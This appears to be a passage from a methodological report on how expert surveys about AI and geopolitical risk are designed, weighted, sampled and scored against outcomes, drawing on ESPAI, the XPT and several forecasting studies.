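If every answer counts equally, the mean is 7.7%. If each answer counts in proportion to the rating, it is

(25·1·4% + 31·2·5% + 34·3·8% + 8·4·20% + 2·5·40%) / (25·1 + 31·2 + 34·3 + 8·4 + 2·5) ≈ 9.8%.

Other rules that sound equally reasonable give other results:

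| Rule | Group mean |
|---|---|
| Every answer counts equally | 7.7% |
| Weight equals the rating, from 1 to 5 | 9.8% |
| The same, but with the scale numbered from 0 to 4 | 11.4% |
| Only people with a rating of 4 or 5 count | 24% |

Renumbering the scale raises the weighted mean by more than one and a half points, even though no one's answer has changed. The scale only ranks people by self-rated expertise. The weighted mean gives someone who chooses 4 twice the weight of someone who chooses 2, but nothing shows that the first person knows twice as much.

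Weighting also makes the result less precise. If answers vary about as much at every rating, the mean weighted from 1 to 5 is only as precise as an unweighted mean of 84 people. The 24% figure depends on ten people, and two of them contribute a third of it. A team that weights or filters answers should also publish the equal-weight result, so readers can see how much the rule changes it.

### What changes the rating itself

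The label "extremely expert" has no stated comparison group. A lawyer who follows foreign news closely might choose 4 if she compares herself with her neighbours and 2 if she compares herself with diplomats. A survey team can reduce this ambiguity by tying the labels to something people have done. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, describe a 1997 survey in which respondents were to choose 4 or 5 only if they had written articles or other analytic work on the topic. In 1988, respondents had only judged whether a good portion of their career had involved studying nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. A researcher with a long career studying the topic but no written work on it would count as an expert under the 1988 wording but not under the 1997 wording.

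Such differences can change a published result. Suppose that in the pandemic example a looser label leads eight of the people who rated themselves 3 to choose 4 instead. Their answers still average 8%, but the mean among those who rate themselves 4 or 5 drops from 24% to about 17%. A reader might think the experts had become less worried.

The team also has to decide whether to ask for one rating per field or one per question. In the tournament that Satopää and colleagues studied, forecasters rated themselves on each question, such as whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expansion of the European bailout fund by November 2011, or whether Japan's Nikkei stock index would finish above a certain level. A single rating for "world affairs" would have hidden the difference between someone who knows European politics and someone who knows Asian stock markets. But rating every question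 takes time, and a rating given right next to a forecast may partly reflect how sure the person feels about that forecast, which is less of a problem when the rating covers a whole field.

The order of the self-rating and the forecasting questions may also matter. A respondent who has just called herself an expert may feel she should give a bold or precise forecast. One who rates herself afterwards may give a lower rating because the questions were harder than she expected. A team can test for both effects by randomising the order and comparing the ratings and forecasts of the two groups. This test isn't possible when the ratings determine which questions a person sees.

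### Self-ratings in a geopolitical tournament

Satopää and colleagues analysed forecasts from 2,365 people on 166 questions about international events between September 2011 and May 2013. All participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and each received $150 regardless of accuracy. A public ranking of the twenty best forecasters gave them an incentive to be accurate. Participants rated their expertise from 1 to 5, and 56% of the ratings were a 1 or a 2. Only 2.1% were a 5, which is about 16 people on an average question.

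The analysis asks how far each rating group's forecasts were from the best estimate that the whole crowd's information allowed. It converts every probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50% and grow towards infinity as *p* approaches 100%. It then assumes that

stated log odds = *b* × log odds of the best estimate + random error,

with a separate *b* for each rating group. If *b* is below 1, the group is *underconfident*, meaning that its forecasts are too close to 50%. For example, if the best estimate is 90%, a group with a *b* of 0.6 would typically say 79%, and one with a *b* of 0.8 would say 85%.

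All five groups were underconfident, but less so as the rating rose. According to the model, the people who chose 5 were almost certainly the least underconfident, but the two lowest groups were not reliably different. Satopää and colleagues conclude that people are poor at judging how little they know about an unfamiliar topic. This suggests that extra levels at the bottom of the scale add little.

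The ratings therefore contained some information. A person who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question has no reason to answer anything but 50%, and each relevant fact should move her away from it. One would expect people who know more to give forecasts further from 50%, and to be right to do so.

This result is about groups, so it does not show that a person who chooses 5 is more accurate than one who chooses 3. A group can be underconfident even if each member is well calibrated. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, receive independent evidence of equal strength, and each arrive at 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should say about 84%.

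Satopää and colleagues also compared seven ways of combining the forecasts by their Brier scores (lower is better). A moving average that gave each rating group the weight that had worked best on other questions came last, with a score of 0.111. A method that ignored the ratings scored 0.100. The best method, which scored 0.096, estimated *b* for each group and corrected for the underconfidence. The methods differ in several respects, so the scores do not isolate the value of the ratings, but they show that weighting each rating group well is not enough to make a good forecast.

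To make the correction, analysts also need to estimate *b*, which they can do only once they know the outcomes of many forecast events. They can't estimate it directly for HLMI or human extinction. They could estimate it from shorter-run questions, but would then have to assume that it stays the same for questions about the distant future.

### Specialists on conflicts, nuclear weapons and borders

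Other comparisons use career experience or specialisation to identify experts. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 expert and 169 novice forecasts of what the parties to eight real conflicts would decide. The experts were little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

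A different question format didn't help the novices either. Some imagined 100 similar situations and said how often each decision would occur, while others picked the most likely decision. The 89 forecasts in the first format were no more accurate than the 96 in the second.

Decisions by adversaries may be especially hard to predict, since each side has reasons to hide its plans. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which knowledge was more likely to improve forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, respondents estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chances of border changes and successful secessions. The last of these forecasts could not be fully checked until 2022.

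Four of 13 respondents in 1988 and 11 of 34 in 1997 counted as experts on nuclear proliferation. Nine of the 1997 respondents counted as experts on borders. The table covers all three time spans.

| | Nuclear experts | Others on nuclear questions | Border experts | Others on border questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
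| Forecasts below 50% that proved wrong | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

The experts were clearly more accurate on nuclear proliferation. Both groups overestimated the risk, but the experts did so less, even though Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers in their own field to make their work look important. The experts had no advantage on borders, although the survey team had identified them in much the same way. A self-rating that predicts accuracy on one topic may therefore not predict it on another.

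Even the result on nuclear weapons is fragile. Only three countries changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), so the outcome depended heavily on a few successes. Respondents had about a minute per country. They answered in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round very small probabilities down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues describe their own measures of expertise as inadequate.

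The 1997 respondents also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Time span | Nuclear experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack happened in the first 25 years, so the experts have the better average score so far, 0.01 against 0.06 for the others. An attack by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the experts scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73. The same problem affects any question about a rare catastrophe, because the people who give the lowest probability have the best score until the catastrophe happens. For 50 and 100 years, the two groups agree so closely that it would hardly matter which one a reader trusted.

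### An experiment with news of a failed pilot

A real expert should also respond sensibly to new information. The experiment with 280 academics and policy researchers tested this using a field trial in Pakistan, in which provincial politicians sent recorded phone messages to households. Some messages included a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The researchers running the trial wanted to know whether such calls improved people's opinions of the politicians and the government.

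The 280 participants forecast the effects of the calls and the share of households that would pick up the phone and answer the question. Before forecasting this share, a random half of the participants saw the results of a pilot that had found no effects. The other half saw them afterwards.

On average, the half that saw the results first gave forecasts that were 5 percentage points lower for picking up the phone and 8 points lower for answering the question. For the second forecast, the size of the change depended on self-rated familiarity with research on using information technology to improve governance:

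| Self-rating | Effect of seeing the pilot results first |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | −16 points |
| Familiar | −0.4 points |

The self-declared experts barely reacted. Lower forecasts would have been more accurate here, because the average forecast, just over 50%, was about 25 points too high. There was no similar difference in the forecasts of how many households would answer the phone.

Experts who change their answers little in response to new evidence may be giving it the weight it deserves rather than being stubborn. The pilot showed that the calls had not changed opinions, which is only indirect evidence about how many people would press a key, so someone who knows this kind of research might reasonably discount it. In Roth and Wohlfart's recession experiment, too, people who were surer of their first answer changed it less, which makes sense if they already knew more.

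The design also leaves some doubt about the finding. The half that saw the pilot results first had already forecast the effects of the calls, while the other half forecast the responses at the start, so question order could explain part of the difference. Familiarity was not randomly assigned, so familiar and unfamiliar participants may have differed in other ways. The published account also numbers the familiarity scale in opposite directions in two places, with 4 as the most familiar answer in one and the least familiar in the other. The analysts probably just recoded the answers, but a mistake would reverse the finding. Survey teams should publish their answer labels in words alongside the numbers.

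If the finding holds more generally, self-declared experts whose answers hardly change when they see a chart of past values may already know what it shows, or they may be ignoring it.

### Admission to a study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used both credentials and self-ratings. To take part, people needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI research lab or a government AI agency, or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The 272 participants then chose which of 24 risk areas they had relevant expertise in. They estimated severity only in those areas, so each area had between 34 and 163 respondents.

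This is a different population from ESPAI's. A researcher who has published a faster image-recognition method can qualify for ESPAI without any interest in the dangers of AI. Many routes into the risk study required work on governance, safety or risk, and people worried about AI are more likely to choose such work. The team contacted 826 people by direct invitation or through referrals from other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. The other 109 or so respondents came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. The team warns that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts, and that experts may be especially concerned about their own area.

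The second problem also affects comparisons between risks. The study puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false or misleading information, but the groups who gave these two estimates only partly overlapped. If all specialists overstated the risk in their own area equally, every figure would be too high but the ranking would still be correct. The ranking could also be wrong if specialists in dangerous capabilities overstated their risk more than specialists in misinformation overstated theirs.

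One question went to all participants, who chose the three risks that concerned them most from the full list of 24. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on this question but twentieth in the severity ratings. The team suggests that people may have been reacting to prominent risks outside their own expertise, or to something the severity scale did not cover. Choosing three concerns is also a different task from estimating severity, so the gap does not measure how much specialists exaggerate.

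Ratings from outsiders would measure this more directly. If each of the 272 participants had also rated three randomly chosen areas outside their expertise, each area would have received about 34 outside ratings, as many as there were specialists in the smallest group. Consistently higher ratings from specialists would still not prove exaggeration, since specialists may know of dangers that outsiders overlook.

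### Why the most engaged researchers may see more risk

Grace and colleagues report that ESPAI respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability. Seniority made little difference to this forecast.

Learning could explain the result. A researcher who reads the arguments for the first time may discover problems she had never considered, such as the difficulty of checking what a very capable system is trying to do. If so, the most engaged respondents are the best informed, and their answers deserve extra weight.

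The difference between the groups could also come from selection. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 researchers initially put the risk at 20% and the other 900 put it at 5%. Half of the worried researchers go on to study the subject, but only 5% of the others do. The engaged group then consists of 50 people who say 20% and 45 who say 5%. Their average is 12.9%, more than twice the 5.8% average among everyone else, even though nobody has changed their mind.

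Selection can continue after people start reading about the risk. Someone who finds it exaggerated will probably return to other work and may later report having thought about it only a little, while someone who becomes alarmed has a reason to keep reading. In that case people do learn from the arguments, but those who concluded that the risk was small are missing from the engaged group.

Evidence from other fields doesn't settle the question. In 1997, nuclear experts gave a lower probability of nuclear war in the next 25 years than other respondents, so people who specialise in a danger do not always rate it higher. The geopolitical tournament also suggests that people with less knowledge stay closer to 50%, so if extremely bad outcomes from AI are very unlikely, less engaged respondents should give higher probabilities. In ESPAI, they gave lower ones. This could mean that the arguments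 contain real reasons for concern, or that the engaged respondents were more worried to begin with.

The XPT shows a similar pattern across groups. Grace and colleagues list these median probabilities that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
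| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.1% to 0.75% |

The specialists in existential risk gave the highest figure, but there were only 15 of them, and the intervals for the three expert groups overlap widely. The superforecasters took part in the same months of discussion and still gave a far lower probability. So exposure to the arguments is not enough to bring everyone to the experts' view, which counts against the simplest version of the learning explanation. The superforecasters may, however, have lacked the technical background to judge some of the arguments.

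Which of the two explanations is right matters less for ESPAI's overall average than for its subgroups. If the 10.3% who had thought extensively about social impacts gave a probability ten points higher than everyone else, they would raise the average by only about one point. The explanation matters much more for a survey that admits only people who work on AI risk, or one that weights answers by how much people have thought about the subject.

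A survey team could separate learning from selection by assigning the reading at random. It could ask several hundred AI researchers for their probability of an extremely bad outcome, then pay half of them to spend ten hours on the strongest arguments on both sides and the other half to read about an unrelated subject. If the first half then reported clearly higher probabilities, studying the arguments would be at least part of the explanation. This would not prove the higher figure right, because ten hours of vivid scenarios can make an event seem more likely without providing good evidence for it.

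## Testing a survey for design effects and checking its accuracy

A survey team that wants to know whether its questionnaire influenced the answers has to plan the test before sending the first invitation. If the team instead compares two surveys afterwards, a difference in results could also come from who replied or from events between the surveys. The forecasts may be poor even if the survey passes every test of its wording, and the team can discover this only by comparing them with outcomes.

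### From pilot interviews to publication

The cheapest way to test a survey is to interview people as they fill in a trial version. AI Impacts did this for ESPAI, asking test respondents to say aloud what they thought each question meant and how they reached an answer. Such an interview could reveal, for example, that someone reads the loss-of-control question as assuming that humans have already lost control. If a fifth of all respondents would misread a question, ten interviews have an 89% chance of including at least one person who does, but the chance falls to 40% if only a twentieth would misread it. Interviews are little help in detecting anchoring, because people rarely notice that a number on the page has influenced them.

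The team then assigns the versions at random. ESPAI randomizes almost every question separately, so the version of the extinction question someone gets doesn't affect which version of another question they get. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, but some readers concluded from the low counts that many respondents had skipped the questions about extinction. A team can prevent this misunderstanding by publishing how many people saw each version as well as how many answered.

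The team should next check whether the answers are coherent. Deleting incoherent answers, such as probabilities that fall over time, can bias the result if careless people tend to err in one direction, so the team should report its figures with and without those answers. Other contradictions appear only when groups are compared, as with ESPAI's general and loss-of-control questions.

AI Impacts uses the answers to the narrower questions as a lower limit for the general probability, which assumes that groups who answered different questions would give consistent answers. By that argument, the 2023 median for loss of control would put the general probability at 10% or more, but the people who answered the general question gave a median of 5%.

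Comparisons over time require the same question versions in every round. ESPAI's wording has stayed almost identical since 2016, apart from new questions and small edits to outdated task descriptions. The drawback is that early mistakes remain. To replace a bad question, the team can give the old version to a random half of respondents in one round and the new version to the other half. If the median answer is 2050 with the old version and 2040 with the new one, readers of later rounds know that the new wording alone makes the date about ten years earlier.

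Finally, the team should publish the results of every version of the survey, including those that made no difference. If it tries six wordings and reports only the two whose results differ most, design effects will look larger than they are. Reporting only the pooled figure would hide those effects.

### How many respondents a comparison needs

If the answers have a standard deviation of *σ* and *n* people answer each version, the 95% interval around the difference between two means is

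± 1.96 · *σ* · √(2/*n*).

With a *σ* of 25 percentage points, a realistic figure for questions on which experts disagree as much as they do about extinction, this gives:

| Respondents per version | 95% interval for the difference | True difference a team would detect four times out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13 points | 18 points |
| 100 | ±7 points | 10 points |
| 300 | ±4 points | 6 points |
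| 1,200 | ±2 points | 3 points |

Halving the interval's width takes four times as many respondents. ESPAI is large enough for this, but a panel of 60 specialists can detect only very large effects. If two versions differ by 3 points in such a panel, the true effect could be from −10 to +16 points, so the researchers can't claim that the wording made no difference.

Comparing effects between subgroups takes even more respondents. Suppose a team has 300 respondents per version, half of them senior researchers, and wants to know whether the wording affects senior researchers less than junior ones. It can estimate the effect in each group to within about 5.7 points, but the difference between the two effects only to within about 8 points.

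Testing many differences also produces false positives. If a team makes 20 independent comparisons and none reflects a real effect, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks significant at the usual 5% level. Teams should therefore name their main comparisons in advance.

The formula applies to means. Medians can jump from one round number to the next, as ESPAI's did between 2023 and 2024. The share of people who answer at least 10% is steadier. With 300 respondents per version, the team can estimate a difference in that share to within about 8 points.

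### Who answered

For ESPAI's 2024 round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people responded, a rate of 10%, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The response rate for the 2023 round was 15%.

Nonresponse is a separate problem from design effects. The same kinds of people are missing from every version of the survey, so comparing versions is still fair for those who took part. But random assignment cannot show the views of the 90% who did not take part.

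Below Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post about the 2023 results, a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks of AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently. How much this matters depends on how strongly concern affects participation. If a share *s* of respondents is concerned, and concerned researchers are *k* times as likely to respond as others, the share among everyone invited is

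*s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

In 2024, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The table shows what this would mean for all the researchers invited:

| Concerned researchers' response rate, relative to others | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| The same | 51% |
| 1.5 times as high | 41% |
| Twice as high | 34% |
| Three times as high | 26% |

AI Impacts replies that a large bias is unlikely. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so few people should have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Among people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the 5% who dropped out were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of the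 rest had skipped the final extinction question, the median would still have been 5%.

The team also tried different logos and affiliations in its 2022 invitations, including those of organisations known for their concern about AI. Response rates hardly differed, although AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment.

The most persuasive part of the reply is AI Impacts' finding that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about AI's social impacts. People who take the survey because they are worried about AI have probably given those impacts some thought, so the finding suggests that they are not the reason for the 5%.

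The opposite problem is still possible, because researchers who find such forecasts pointless could be missing from both groups, and they may also have thought little about the forecasts. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who declined its survey to explain why. Only twelve replied, and two of them had declined because they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down.

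The reply also defends a median of 5%, but the 2024 median was 10%. Only 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median for all invited researchers would be below 10% if concerned people were just 5% more likely to respond. A careful reader can rely on the finding that typical researchers do not consider the risk negligible, but should give little weight to the change from 5% to 10%, especially because the response rate fell between the two rounds.

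Grace and colleagues found that most demographic groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. Women responded at only 66% of the overall rate, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. If their average answer differed from everyone else's by five points, correcting the imbalance would change the overall average by less than 0.2 points. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate made the published figure slightly too low.

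Such comparisons cover only traits that the team can look up. AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to pay a random group much more than the usual $50. If 40% of that group responded instead of 10%, and their median answer was the same, there would be much less reason to worry about people who didn't respond. A cheaper check would be to compare early and late respondents. In 2022, 8–9% answered the first invitation, and about 17% had answered after several reminders. If people who needed three reminders gave lower probabilities than people who answered at once, those who never replied might have given even lower ones.

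Reminders can't make up for leaving people off the invitation list. According to Portfolio, the ESPAI team thinks its 2024 sample probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI, because these companies publish less and less at the venues the team uses to compile its list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, only nine of the 227 participants who named their type of organisation worked at such a company, while 102 worked at universities. Staff at these companies may know about unpublished results, but they also have a financial interest in the technology, so it is hard to guess whether their absence raises or lowers the forecasts.

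### Following the same people, and the age of the answers

When a new round gives a different result, researchers may have changed their minds, or different researchers may have replied. A *matched panel*, made up of people who answer the same question in both rounds, separates the two explanations. It also needs fewer people. If *r* is the correlation between each person's first and second answers, the 95% interval for the average change is

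± 1.96 · *σ* · √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*).

With a correlation of 0.7, 90 people who answer twice measure a change as precisely as two separate samples of 300.

The 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* recontacted people from ESPAI's 2016 round. Their pooled date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the panel was so small that the change was not statistically significant. This weak evidence is still a reason not to assume that individual researchers were steadily moving their dates earlier before 2022.

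ESPAI's HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 in the round for which AI Impacts widened its list from two venues to six. Comparing only people from the two original venues would remove the effect of the wider list, and comparing only those who answered in both years would also remove the effect of different people replying. However, members of such a panel drop out, and those who stay may remember their earlier answers or read more about AI because the survey made them curious.

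Besides wording and sampling, the age of the data is a third reason a published figure may not describe what experts think. Respondents to ESPAI's 2024 round answered in December 2024, and Portfolio reported the results in September 2026. In the first year after the survey, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold, according to an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI. The survey can't show whether the same researchers would still have named 2042 for HLMI. Waiting times also go out of date. Portfolio writes that the wait for HLMI had shrunk to 18 years, but that was counted from 2024, and only about 16 years were left when the article appeared.

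### Scoring forecasts that have come due

ESPAI's 2016 round is old enough to test for accuracy. Some respondents gave the probability that machines would be able to do various tasks within ten years, which means by 2026. Others gave dates, and analysts can read their probabilities for 2026 off the fitted curves, then compare the two formats' Brier scores.

Suppose the dates given by one half of the sample imply a 60% chance that machines can do some task by 2026, and the other half gives a probability of 45%. If machines can do the task by then, the penalties are 0.16 for the dates and about 0.30 for the probabilities. If they can't, the penalties are 0.36 and about 0.20. The format that produces earlier dates therefore gets the smaller penalty on every task machines can do by 2026 and the larger one on the rest. Thirty tasks would provide much less evidence than thirty independent tests,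 because the same general progress in AI affects them all. In a decade of rapid progress, the format with the earlier dates would probably score better overall even if it were no better at capturing what researchers know.

A more convincing comparison would include rounds and subjects in which progress fell short of expectations. ESPAI's later rounds will add some evidence. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues found that the pooled forecasts gave several milestones at least a 50% chance by 2028, including AI building a payment website from scratch and writing a song that listeners can't tell from a popular musician's.

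Forecasts with shorter deadlines are already available. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They had mostly found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of its organiser, the AI Digest. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, so they were a much more worried group than ESPAI's respondents. Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems:

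| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two. Some of this accuracy may come from newer information. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. The organisers updated the reference scores several weeks after the survey opened, so earlier and later respondents saw different starting points.

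The forecasters did worse on the effects of AI. They expected three companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Part of the revenue error may be a design effect. The questionnaire gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the questionnaire's figure, and the same multiple of the true total would have been about $21.8 billion. If people reasoned in multiples, as several of their explanations suggest, the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the error. Growth that the forecasters had not expected would account for the rest.

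Another set of questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three levels. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to show much about accuracy. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no valid outcome because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework.

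Participants in the XPT forecast further ahead, and they did badly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's review of the tournament covers forecasts that came due in 2025 on four measures of AI progress: three benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The domain experts had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. The XPT's forecasts covered three years and Epoch AI's only one, but the two groups of forecasters also held very different views on AI, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the longer period.

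### Why a good year may say little about a good decade

If people underestimated benchmark results, it doesn't follow that their dates for HLMI are too late, because the two forecasts require different judgements. A forecaster can predict next year's test scores well by extending a recent trend, whereas the date of HLMI depends on how long the trend lasts and whether test scores carry over to real work. Epoch AI mentions two well-known forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ largely because they disagree about what benchmarks show.

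In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group expecting HLMI later had a small, statistically insignificant advantage. A year of outcomes could not show which group was right about HLMI.

Small errors also grow with time. If a quantity's yearly growth factor is 1.1 times what a forecaster expects, her forecast will be off by a factor of 1.1 after one year and 6.7 after twenty. A slightly noisy one-year test could easily miss such an error. And for events as unlikely as extinction may be, short-run scores barely distinguish a good forecaster from a careless one.

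### An experiment with known answers

Researchers can measure accuracy immediately when they ask about the present. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were attending courses at four defence colleges, and in most classes over 90% took part, so nonresponse is a minor concern. Each person judged how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Most statements were about current facts, and some were forecasts.

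The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so a typical official would have done better answering 50% every time. They did know something, since on average they gave true statements higher probabilities than false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

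The overconfidence measured in such a test depends partly on which statements it includes. People will be wrong more often if a team picks many surprising facts than if it picks facts at random. Friedman used more than 250 questions and found the bias on nearly every subset, as well as in all nineteen classes. The bias was at least as strong in the forecasts. Still, these were quick answers to a questionnaire, and the same officials might do better on a question they had weeks to study.

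The survey included two randomised experiments that are useful for survey designers. In one, some officials first spent an average of two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. These officials had a Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution.

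Because the outcomes were known, the experiment shows which version of the survey was more accurate, not just that the versions differed. But the same training could make estimates less accurate in a survey about extinction. Friedman advises officials to treat an unlikely outcome as having a chance closer to 40% than to 10%. Applying this advice to a well-founded estimate of 1% would make it far worse.

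The other experiment reversed the statement. Half of the officials judged how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half judged the opposite. The two average probabilities should add up to 100%. Across 280 such pairs, the average total was 110%, and 244 pairs exceeded 100%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement is true than why it is false, or they may tend to agree with what they read.

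ESPAI has a question about the probability that AI causes extinction or disempowerment, but not about the probability that it doesn't. If its respondents have the same tendency, the published average is somewhat too high. AI Impacts could check this by asking a random half of the next sample the reversed question. The officials' result is not a guide to how large the gap would be, because most of the questions they answered were not about very unlikely events.

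A survey team could use the same approach to compare answer formats. It could add twenty questions about past AI milestones whose dates few people remember, asking half the sample for the year each milestone happened and the other half for the probability that it had happened by a given year. If one format produced more accurate answers, that would be some reason to trust it more on HLMI, although recalling the past is different from forecasting.

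### A checklist for judging a published survey

1. **What did the question ask?** According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about ESPAI's 2023 round all reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The question also covered permanent disempowerment.
2. **In what form did people answer?** In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, as reported by Playtech, 30.4% of researchers found it very plausible that self-improving AI will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. This does not mean that they gave it any particular probability.
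3. **What else was on the page?** Look for past values, example probabilities, answer categories and earlier questions.
4. **Did the team test other versions?** If it assigned several at random, check the result of each one. If it used only one, the size of any design effect is unknown.
5. **How many people answered this version?** The Cybernews poll had 103 respondents, and 22.3% of them said that artificial general intelligence already exists. Sampling error alone makes that anything from 14% to 30%.
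6. **Who received an invitation, who replied, and whom did the team exclude?** A large sample with a low response rate can still be unrepresentative.
7. **When did people answer?** The publication date may be almost two years later.
8. **How did the team combine the answers?** Look for the mean, the median and the spread.
9. **Have similar forecasts come due?** If so, check how far ahead they looked and whether they concerned test scores or effects on the world.
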